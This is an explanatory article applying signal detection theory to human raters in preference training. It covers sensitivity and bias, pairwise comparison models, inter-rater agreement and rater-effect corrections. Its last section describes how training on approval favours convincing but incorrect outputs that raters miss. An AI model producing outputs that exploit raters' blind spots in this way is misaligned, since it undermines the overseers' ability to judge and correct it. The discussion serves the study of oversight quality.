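# Human raters as signal detectors when AI models are trained on their approval

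## Preference training and the basics of signal detection

Developers train many AI models partly on human judgments of their output. A rater marks an answer good or bad, or picks the better of two, and training then makes answers like the favoured ones more common. How well this works depends on how well raters can tell good answers from bad ones and on how readily they say yes. These two quantities are easy to confuse, but signal detection theory measures them separately. Radar engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s for observers who must decide from noisy evidence whether something is there. Both quantities could change while a model trains on its raters' approval, and the cause could be the raters, the model or both.

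### How preference training works

The usual form of preference training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from the fact that nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can recognise one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert attributes much of the method's success to how much easier it is to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The developer therefore hires raters, people who judge a model's outputs for training or evaluation, and collects their verdicts on the outputs of the model in training, called the policy.

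Raters most often see two outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer, sometimes on a scale of several steps. In other interfaces, they give a score from 1 to 5, or a thumbs up or down on a single output. Much of the detail is lost before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic, in its early work, collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal. The basic detection model applies directly to a thumbs up or down, but a forced choice between two outputs needs a modified version.

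A training run produces far more outputs than people can read. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes dense human feedback across a whole run as infeasible on both computational and logistical grounds. The developer therefore fits a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would say and stands in for them. For yes-or-no verdicts, the reward model gives each output y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the fitting procedure adjusts the scores until

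probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(x, y)))

matches the raters' recorded verdicts as closely as possible. A score of 0 then means an even chance of approval, and a score of 2 a chance of about 88%. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, a reward model that fits them well will score that kind of wrong answer highly.

In the last step the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward outputs with higher scores. Most versions subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the algorithm maximizes

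average r(x, y) − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. With a small λ or a long run, optimization pressure is high: training pushes the policy hard toward whatever scores well.

Developers then repeat the cycle with new outputs, because verdicts are most useful when they concern the current model or a close relative. Vendors deliver the data in weekly batches, according to Lambert, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in fourteen stages. Raters in a late stage judge a model that earlier verdicts have already shaped.

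Human verdicts are only one source of training signal. A program can often decide which answer is right in mathematics, or for an instruction such as starting every sentence with the same letter. Developers also use verdicts from other AI models, and the mix of human and AI data behind the latest models is not public. Human raters matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where an auditor will find it hardest to tell whether the raters were right. Outside researchers also have little data to study. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

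Mistakes in the verdicts may persist through every stage of this process. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's condition during a session systematically distorts the labels, and that the distortion survives reward modelling and later training. The cause might be a tired rater who no longer notices errors, or an impatient one who notices them and approves the output anyway. These two causes could produce similar labels but would need quite different remedies.

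### The detection model

To score a rater, a researcher needs a gold label for each output. This label is the best available verdict on whether the output is correct, and it must come from a source independent of the rater. Each of the rater's judgments then falls into one of four cells.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Hit | Miss |
| Output is incorrect | False approval | Correct rejection |

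The hit rate H is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves. The false approval rate F, which detection theorists call the false alarm rate, is the share of incorrect outputs that the rater approves. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F contain all the information in the table.

Annotation researchers have long kept two error rates for each rater. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) traces the practice to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 gave every annotator a separate "sensitivity" and "specificity". In their usage, sensitivity is the hit rate and specificity is 1 − F. Detection theory uses "sensitivity" differently, because it is meant to explain where the two rates come from.

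Signal detection theory treats a rater's impression of how good an output is as a noisy number, called the evidence. It is noisy because the same output can look a little better or worse depending on what the rater notices. Correct outputs produce more evidence on average than incorrect ones, but the two distributions overlap, so a clumsy correct proof can look worse than a fluent wrong one. The rater approves whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold. In the standard version, both distributions are normal and have equal standard deviations (the equal-variance assumption), and this shared standard deviation is the unit of the scale.

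Put the zero of the scale halfway between the two distributions. Let d′ (read "d-prime") be the distance between their centres, so that correct outputs centre on +d′/2 and incorrect ones on −d′/2, and let c be the position of the threshold. The hit rate is the part of the correct distribution that lies above c, and the false approval rate is the part of the incorrect distribution that lies above it:

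H = Φ(d′/2 − c)  and  F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Write z for its inverse, which turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations, and the two equations become z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

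A rater with d′ = 0 approves correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate. When c is zero, the rater's miss rate equals their false-approval rate. A negative c indicates a lenient rater, and a positive c a strict one. The threshold is a fixed point on the rater's scale of evidence, whereas c is the position of that point relative to the midpoint between the distributions. If the outputs change so that the distributions move, c can change even when the rater's threshold stays the same.

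If d′ stays constant while the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient, the pairs (F, H) trace a curve from the bottom left corner of a square to the top right, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. At d′ = 0 the curve is the diagonal. As d′ grows, it bows toward the top left corner, where the rater would approve every correct output and no incorrect one. A rater who changes only their threshold stays on the same curve and moves to a different one only when their sensitivity changes. Under equal variance, the area under the curve is Φ(d′/√2), which is also the probability that a randomly chosen correct output produces more evidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

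Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, d′ cannot be computed for a rater who approved all of 20 correct outputs. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends it for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. The hit rate becomes 20.5/21, or about 0.976, and its z value is about 1.98. With few items, the correction strongly affects the result.

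### Three raters and two ways to lose accuracy

Suppose that three raters each judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs.

| Rater | Correct outputs approved | Incorrect outputs approved | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| B | 90 | 47 | 71.5% | 1.36 | −0.60 |
| C | 77 | 34 | 71.5% | 1.15 | −0.16 |

For Rater A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of 1.366 and a c of −0.159. For Rater B, the z values are 1.282 and −0.075, which gives a d′ of 1.357. B separates correct from incorrect outputs almost as well as A, but is 3.5 points less accurate because B has a lower threshold for approving. A stricter rater on nearly the same ROC curve, with a c of +0.5, would approve about 57 correct outputs and 12 incorrect ones.

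If a developer sees accuracy fall from 75% to 71.5% over a training run, the raters may have gone from A to B or from A to C, and the accuracy figure is the same either way. Clearer instructions about how much doubt should count against an output might return B to A's criterion. They would do little for C, who already has the same criterion as A but is less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and who needs more time, better tools or more knowledge of the subject.

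Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct. If 90% of the outputs were correct, A would score 79% and B about 86%, even though neither had changed how they judge. B is more accurate than A when the base rate is above roughly 63%. Since preference training is supposed to raise the share of correct outputs, a lenient rater's accuracy should rise over a successful run whether or not their judgment improves.

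Samples of this size also limit the conclusions that can be drawn. If A and B judged separate sets of outputs, their difference in c would be about three standard errors and their difference in accuracy less than one, so a researcher could detect the criterion shift but could not distinguish the accuracy difference from noise. Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely because the standard error of each d′ is about 0.2, as large as the difference in d′ between A and C.

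Leniency is no fault in itself. For any observer there is a threshold that yields the best results on average, and it depends on the base rate and on the stakes. The formula appears in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* for people hunting errors. Restated for people approving outputs, it sets the threshold where the evidence is β\* times as likely to come from a correct output as from an incorrect one:

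β\* = [P(incorrect) / P(correct)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false approval) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Under equal variance, the best criterion is then c = ln(β\*)/d′. When half the outputs are correct and the stakes are even, β\* is 1 and the best c is 0, so both A and B are somewhat too generous. If 69% of outputs were correct, B's −0.60 would be about optimal. A rater who becomes more lenient as the policy improves may be responding sensibly to better outputs, but an observer who saw only c could not tell this from carelessness.

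The near-equality of A and B depends on the equal-variance assumption, which often fails in experiments on perception. Plotted as z(H) against z(F), the ROC curve becomes a straight line whose slope s is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. For raters, the noise is incorrect outputs and the signal is correct ones. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* reports a median slope of 0.86 in one detection experiment, where equal variances would give 1. The index for unequal variances, d_a, divides the distance between the two centres by the root mean square of the two standard deviations: d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]. It reduces to d′ when s is 1. With a slope of 0.86, Rater A would have a d_a of 1.39 and Rater B a slightly higher one of 1.44. Because s cannot be estimated from a single pair of rates, researchers usually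 ask for confidence ratings, which act as several thresholds at once. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* used such ratings for individual listeners and showed that one met the assumption and another clearly violated it. For AI outputs, s could be above or below 1. Wrong answers that range from absurd to almost right would widen the incorrect distribution and push s above 1.

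### Human overseers as detectors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying this model to people who supervise AI systems in use. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight in high-risk settings. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight can only be effective if the overseer reliably detects errors, so research should examine what affects an overseer's sensitivity to errors and tendency to report them. Features of the task, the system and the person can each affect either one. The researchers count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, but someone has to choose a standard of fairness before an overseer's judgment about unfairness can be scored as a hit or a miss.

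In their account, the signal is an error and "yes" means reporting it, the reverse of a rater's approval. If H and F are the rater's hit and false alarm rates, their hit rate is 1 − F and their false alarm rate is 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) equals −z(p), d′ is unchanged and c changes sign. An overseer who is reluctant to report errors therefore has a positive criterion on their scale and a negative one on the rater's.

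Later experiments have found that people's criteria can shift without a detectable change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026) build on the proposal in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time, shown in one of several formats. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation accepted a theme more readily, with c falling 0.19 to 0.34 below a strict baseline of 1.16, depending on the format. Those who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation did not differ significantly from those working alone. Each participant did only ten training trials and ten test trials, too few to rule out a modest difference in sensitivity, so the shift in c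 is the firmer result.

The same analysis works when the overseer is an AI model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant, sometimes one that broke a stated requirement. The assistant attached an account of its own checking, which varied in detail. The models almost never approved a bad recommendation at any level of detail, but in the most susceptible model, approval of good recommendations fell from 42% to 4% as the accounts grew longer. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the criterion shifting toward rejection. Because false approvals were so close to zero, any estimate of d′ for that model depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The evidence that the model became stricter is therefore stronger than the evidence that its sensitivity stayed the same.

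In all of this work, the items were fixed before anyone judged them, whether they were word puzzles, restaurant recommendations, or the tones and radar traces of the classical experiments. Likewise, a radiologist who misses one tumour does not make the next one harder to see. Oversight of deployed systems allows for some feedback. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which overseers gather evidence from cues, intervene when they have enough, and then monitor the changed system. It lists retraining as one possible intervention. In preference training, every verdict feeds into retraining, and the training rewards outputs for getting past the raters.

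A false approval does more harm in training than in ordinary oversight, where it lets one bad output through. In training it becomes an example for the reward model, which then scores outputs that no person will read. When half the outputs are correct, 27% of the outputs Rater A approves are wrong, as are 34% of those Rater B approves. These mistakes partly cancel out over many verdicts if they are scattered, but not if they cluster on a recognisable kind of output, and the policy can then gain reward by producing more of that kind. H and F cannot reveal such a cluster because they are averages over all outputs.

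Sensitivity also depends on the policy. It is the distance between two distributions of evidence, and the policy produces the outputs behind both, so training can change d′ and c even if the rater doesn't change. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare compliance checklists with empirical tests of whether overseers catch errors, and suggest combining the two. They leave open how often to repeat the empirical tests, for example after system updates or changes of personnel. Preference training updates the policy constantly, so d′ and c estimated from the first batch of verdicts are weak evidence about how the same raters will judge the policy ten batches later.

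## Pairwise comparisons and judgments with no known right answer

Raters in preference training mostly choose between two outputs without saying whether either one deserves approval, so the data contain no hit rate or false approval rate. The detection model still applies if it describes a rater comparing two noisy impressions, and psychologists worked out the mathematics for that a generation before signal detection theory.

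### Choosing the better of two outputs

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things forms an impression of each, with some random error, and picks the one that makes the stronger impression. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, set out the simplest version of the model for people judging image quality. Let output i have quality q_i, and let the rater's impression of it vary normally around q_i with standard deviation σ. If the errors for the two outputs are independent and equally large, the difference between the impressions is also normal, with mean q_i − q_j and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The rater picks i when that difference is above zero, so

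P(i chosen over j) = Φ((q_i − q_j) / (σ√2))

Now take one correct and one incorrect output at random. The centres of their evidence distributions lie d′ standard deviations apart, and the formula becomes

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

The probability that a rater picks the correct output from a pair with one correct and one incorrect output is the area under the rater's ROC curve. Rater A, with a d′ of 1.37, would pick correctly in 83% of such pairs, compared with 75% accuracy on single outputs, because two impressions carry more information than one. Raters B and C were both 71.5% accurate on single outputs, but B would be right in 83% of pairs and C in 79%.

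Reward models generally use a slightly different curve, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

If the gap in Bradley–Terry scores is about 1.2 times d′, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves never differ by more than one percentage point. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the differences minor and the choice between the models a matter of preference. The differences matter most for near-unanimous pairs, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will pick the worse output more often. At a d′ of 4, itps this rate at about 0.8%, compared with 0.2% under Thurstone's model.

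Under either model, choices depend only on the ratio of the quality difference to the rater's noise, so a small difference and a noisy rater can produce the same pattern of choices. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) makes the noise explicit for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The method's main setting, β, is the ratio of λ, the penalty for departing from the starting model, to the scale of the raters' noise. The usual formulation fixes that scale at 1. If the noise doubled during a project while β stayed the same, the implied λ would double too.

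### What happens to leniency

A lenient rater can be described as adding the same bonus to the evidence for every output. In a comparison, the bonus appears on both sides and cancels, so Raters A and B look almost identical. Similarly, adding 5 to every score from a reward model fitted to comparisons changes none of its predictions. With thumbs up and down, a score of 0 meant an even chance of approval, but here it doesn't. A developer who collects only comparisons can't tell from them whether raters have become easier to please.

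Raters use rating scales differently, and pairwise comparisons remove that variation. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, found that raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters agreed more when they made comparisons. The correlation between each rater's ranking and the consensus was 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

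A rater's standards can still affect a comparison through the answer options. If the interface allows ties, each rater has to decide how large a difference justifies a choice, and in the aesthetic study tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%. Raters also have to set thresholds when they label how strongly they prefer an output. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA bought from two vendors. One vendor's raters more often called an output "better" or "much better", while the other's chose ratings closer to the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently, but the prompts also differed.

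The researchers' interface let raters make one absolute judgment, that neither response was valid. This option could have shown whether raters' minimum standards were changing. The researchers removed every pair for which any rater chose it, which makes sense for training a reward model but discards the only direct evidence of a threshold.

### Position bias

A habit of favouring the first or second output does not cancel, because it adds evidence on one side only. Let b be the bonus that a rater gives to whichever output comes first. The rater is then right with probability Φ((d′ + b)/√2) when the better output comes first and Φ((d′ − b)/√2) when it comes second. Writing p₁ and p₂ for those two probabilities,

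d′ = [z(p₁) + z(p₂)] / √2  and  b = [z(p₁) − z(p₂)] / √2

A rater who chooses correctly in 88% of pairs when the better output comes first, and in 77% when it comes second, has a d′ of 1.35 and a b of 0.31. Calculating these values requires gold labels. Without gold labels, a researcher can still show a pair again in the opposite order and check whether the rater's choice changes. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons, and people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

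An uneven split between first and second responses is weaker evidence that order biases raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Raters may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also got the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of pairs against 33.9% for the first. But raters saw both responses when they gave those scores, so order could have affected the scores too, and they can't show which explanation is right. The later NVIDIA dataset has almost no overall lean, with a mean preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

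### From agreement to accuracy

Few preference datasets come with gold labels. Their creators usually report how often raters agree, and under strong assumptions that figure can be converted into accuracy. Let two raters each be right with probability p on every pair, and let their mistakes be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

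and, for raters who do better than chance,

p = ½[1 + √(2A − 1)]

An agreement rate of 73% gives a p of 84% and a d′ of √2 × z(0.84), or about 1.4.

| Agreement between two raters | Implied accuracy of each | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.84 |
| 65% | 77% | 1.06 |
| 70% | 82% | 1.27 |
| 73% | 84% | 1.40 |
| 80% | 89% | 1.71 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.29 |

Many studies report Cohen's κ instead of the raw agreement rate A. κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When each option wins half the time, κ equals 2A − 1, and the implied accuracy is ½(1 + √κ).

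The conversion overstates raters' accuracy because real pairs are not equally hard. If 46% of pairs were obvious and raters guessed at random on the rest, two raters would again agree 73% of the time, but each would be right only 73% of the time. As long as raters do no worse than chance on any pair, their average accuracy lies between the agreement rate and the figure in the second column.

When raters share errors, even that lower limit no longer holds. Suppose raters are right 84% of the time, and a fifth of the pairs are then replaced with ones in which the worse output has a misleading appeal, such as length, a confident tone or flattery, so that each rater picks it 90% of the time. The raters agree on 82% of these new pairs, mostly because they make the same mistake. Overall agreement rises from 73% to 75%. Actual accuracy falls from 84% to 69%, but the accuracy calculated with the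 formula rises to 85%. A developer watching agreement over a training run would conclude that the raters had improved slightly.

High agreement between AI judges needs the same caution. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data with language models, people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, and the models agreed with one another on more than 90%. Models trained on similar data could easily have similar faults, so their higher agreement doesn't prove that they judge better than people.

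### Agreement in published datasets

The human figure from *TaP* would imply an accuracy of 89% if all the assumptions held. Other datasets look much worse or much better, and the results depend a good deal on which judgments their creators counted.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgments, before filtering, from two datasets: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, measured by a weighted κ that penalises opposite strong preferences more than small differences of degree. Raters favoured opposite outputs in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

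Reported agreement is far higher after filtering. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues started with a weighted κ of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropping pairs where even those were more than two steps apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Filtering did not make any rater more accurate, and selecting judgments that agree would raise κ even if the raters were guessing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890 after the same selection of similar judgments, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to that step and partly to stricter recruitment and quality control. Because of this selection, comparing the 0.890 with MultiPref's 0.27 doesn't show that raters improved.

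In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. The remaining five reached a Krippendorff's α of 0.47, a measure similar to κ that handles several raters. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, κ averaged 0.68, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 91% under the simple model, but this calculation excludes every pair that either rater called a tie. The moderate α reflects different standards for calling a tie as well as different views about which answer was better.

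Raw agreement can also be high by chance. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when assistants should use remembered preferences, reports a quality check in which two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. Both gave almost everything the same label, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and κ was −0.01. The same could happen with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a policy improves. Once nearly all outputs are good, two raters who approve everything will always agree but catch none of the bad ones.

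### Whether there is a preference to detect

All these calculations assume that one output in each pair is better, but raters often want different things. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements by hand and found that more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt that allowed several readings. Factual or other errors played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Two raters who each apply their own taste perfectly may disagree often, and the formula would wrongly give them low sensitivity. Standard reward models made a similar error, predicting a clear winner for divided pairs much as they did for pairs on which raters agreed.

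In a forced choice, a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are defensible must still pick one, and the record looks the same as a firm conviction. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the options a rater considers reasonable from the one the rater picks, and recommends letting raters mark every reasonable option. In the paper's test with toxicity ratings, the usual way of choosing an AI judge led to one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by allowing for this ambiguity.

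A more radical objection is that some raters have no preference at all. Survey researchers have worried about this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, bring the argument to preference training. They divide raters' responses into four types:

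- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes. It usually survives a change of wording or a second asking.
- A constructed preference comes together on the spot from whatever seems salient, so another occasion may produce another answer.
- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task demands it.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the process, for example when a rater misreads the task.

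In signal detection terms, a rater with a non-attitude toward an item has a d′ of zero for it, and adjusting the threshold can't help. A rater who constructs a preference does use evidence, but that evidence changes with the framing.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores on 100-point scales instead of choosing between outputs. In 136 of 683 candidate pairs from PRISM, the same person had scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart. In about half of these, the model had given different responses, so different scores could have been right. Requiring the same prompt, response and model left 44 cases. The researchers classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100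 on three occasions.

The 57% is a share of cases already selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, so a greeting will nearly always count as a non-attitude.

In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were, and three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. Most of these differences had no consistent direction, and average scores shifted noticeably only for a pair about tampering with a nuclear reactor, from 80 to 65. Human judgments were more stable in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where ten annotators rated 650 items under reworded instructions and agreement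 stayed near a κ of 0.80. Rewording the instructions may therefore affect ratings less than rewording the item itself.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently each rater scored prompts within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variation in the rater's scores within the theme by the variation across random groups of prompts of the same size, and called raters inconsistent if this ratio was above the median. The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent half changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix simulation with panels of five raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did.

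This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it is poor evidence that the excluded raters lacked real preferences, because the ratio does not come from repeated judgments. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in seriousness, and a rater who notices the differences will give more varied scores than one who condemns the whole topic. Some of what Ghafouri and colleagues count as inconsistency could therefore be sensitivity. The safer reading is that the two halves of the pool had different criteria, and there is no gold label to determine which was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

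They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. For a factual claim or a piece of code, a researcher can establish the right answer independently. For matters of taste, d′ has meaning only relative to a chosen standard, such as the rater's own considered view or the majority view of users. A drop in that d′ would show that judgments had moved away from the standard, but they would not necessarily be worse.

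### What repeated judgments can tell

Without gold labels, a rater's own consistency is easiest to measure. If the same person judges the same pair twice and the errors are independent, the formula for agreement applies again, with the rater's settled preference in place of the truth. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of responses to their own earlier queries. They favoured the same response as before 68% of the time, which implies that a single judgment matches a settled preference about 80% of the time. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because a change from a slight preference to a tie counted as inconsistent.

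Agreement was 74% for pairs where people had first expressed a strong preference and 59% for slight ones. Thurstone's model predicts this pattern, though with 46 and 29 pairs the gap could be chance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. Even with that many repeats, the standard error of one person's consistency would be about ten percentage points.

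Repeating a comparison measures only random error, and this works only if the rater has neither remembered the earlier answer nor changed their mind. A rater who always picks the longer output will be perfectly consistent, and so will one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

### Estimating accuracy from several raters

When three or more raters judge the same items, their pattern of agreement can show which of them are more accurate. Dawid and Skene's method uses this pattern to estimate each rater's two error rates without gold labels. It starts with a provisional set of answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The resulting rates convert directly into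 d′ and c.

A simplified version for comparisons shows why it works. If raters 1 and 2 make independent mistakes, their accuracies and their agreement rate satisfy

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters give three such equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the equations give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for raters 1, 2 and 3.

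The method assumes that, given the right answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose raters 1 and 2 fall for some of the same misleading outputs, so that they agree on 86% of pairs even though each is as accurate as before. The equations now estimate accuracy at 99% for rater 1, 87% for rater 2 and 66% for rater 3, which overrates the two who share errors and underrates the independent rater. If an error misleads most of the pool, the method will treat the wrong answer as correct and lower its accuracy estimates for the raters who weren't misled.

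Welinder and colleagues proposed a model in 2010 that is closer to signal detection theory. Each item has a hidden position on one or more attributes. Each annotator perceives that position with some noise, weighs the attributes, and says yes when the total exceeds a threshold. The amount of noise, the weights and the threshold are specific to each annotator. With a single attribute, this is the signal detection model without known right answers, so it separates poor perception from an unusual threshold. With several attributes, it can also reveal groups of annotators who care about different things. It still assumes that the noise is independent between annotators and that good and bad items form distinguishable clusters. If all the raters give weight to length, the model may divide long outputs from short ones and label the long ones good.

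Item response models, which testing companies use to correct for harsh examiners, concentrate on the threshold. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a version called the many-facet Rasch model. For an output n, a quality dimension i and a rater j, it sets

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

where P_k is the probability of score k. Here θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of scoring well on that dimension, and ρ the severity of the rater. The term τ describes where that rater places the boundary between neighbouring scores. For a simple thumbs up or down, the formula also shows why comparisons conceal severity. If a rater approves exactly one of two outputs, the probability that it is the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and ρ has dropped out.

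Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used scores that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles in an early OpenAI study of preference training. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also avoided the ends of the scale. After the scores were corrected for these differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking, above the human-written summaries and the model with the highest raw score. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. They fitted a separate statistical model for each policy because they could not estimate a joint one, so the corrected scores may not share a common scale.

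The correction requires enough overlap between raters to compare them, since otherwise a severe rater is indistinguishable from one who happened to receive poor outputs. It also assumes that all raters respond equally strongly to quality, so it estimates severity but not sensitivity. It measures severity only relative to the other raters, so if all 15 became more lenient by the same amount, every ρ would stay the same and the estimated quality of the summaries would rise. To distinguish this from real improvement, the developer would need anchor items, which are outputs of known quality that raters judge again at intervals.

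## How optimizing for approval changes what raters see

Training keeps replacing the outputs that raters judge, so d′ and c can both change during a project even if the rater's knowledge, patience and standards stay the same.

### Why an unchanged rater can do worse

Raters approve some incorrect outputs because they look good, and a reward model fitted to their verdicts learns those mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes this as a limitation that better technique cannot remove, because the reward model learns from approval rather than from quality itself. Training therefore favours convincing incorrect outputs over clumsy ones.

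If all of this holds, the incorrect outputs a rater sees late in training will be harder to recognise than those in the first batch. Selection by score is enough to cause this, even if the policy doesn't represent the rater or aim to mislead anyone.

Training on approval favours outputs that look right, whether or not they are correct. If correct and incorrect outputs gain equally in how right they look, the distance between them stays the same, and so does the rater's sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell them apart. Sensitivity falls only if the incorrect outputs gain more. An experiment in which people judged answers and code directly addresses whether this happens.

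### Three sources of drift

Suppose that incorrect outputs become more convincing by δ standard deviations, while the correct outputs and the rater stay as they were. The centre of the incorrect distribution moves from −d′/2 to −d′/2 + δ, so the distance between the centres shrinks by δ. The midpoint rises by δ/2. The threshold has not moved, so its position relative to the midpoint falls by δ/2:

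new d′ = d′ − δ  and  new c = c − δ/2

The rater now appears less discerning and more lenient. If correct outputs also gain ε, d′ changes by ε − δ and c falls by (ε + δ)/2, so anything that makes outputs look better in general lowers c.

The other two sources of drift are changes in the rater. If the threshold falls by τ, c falls by τ and d′ stays the same. If more noise in the rater makes the evidence spread k times as widely, d′ and c are both divided by k. The table applies each change to Rater A, who approved 80% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones.

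| Change | Hit rate | False approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
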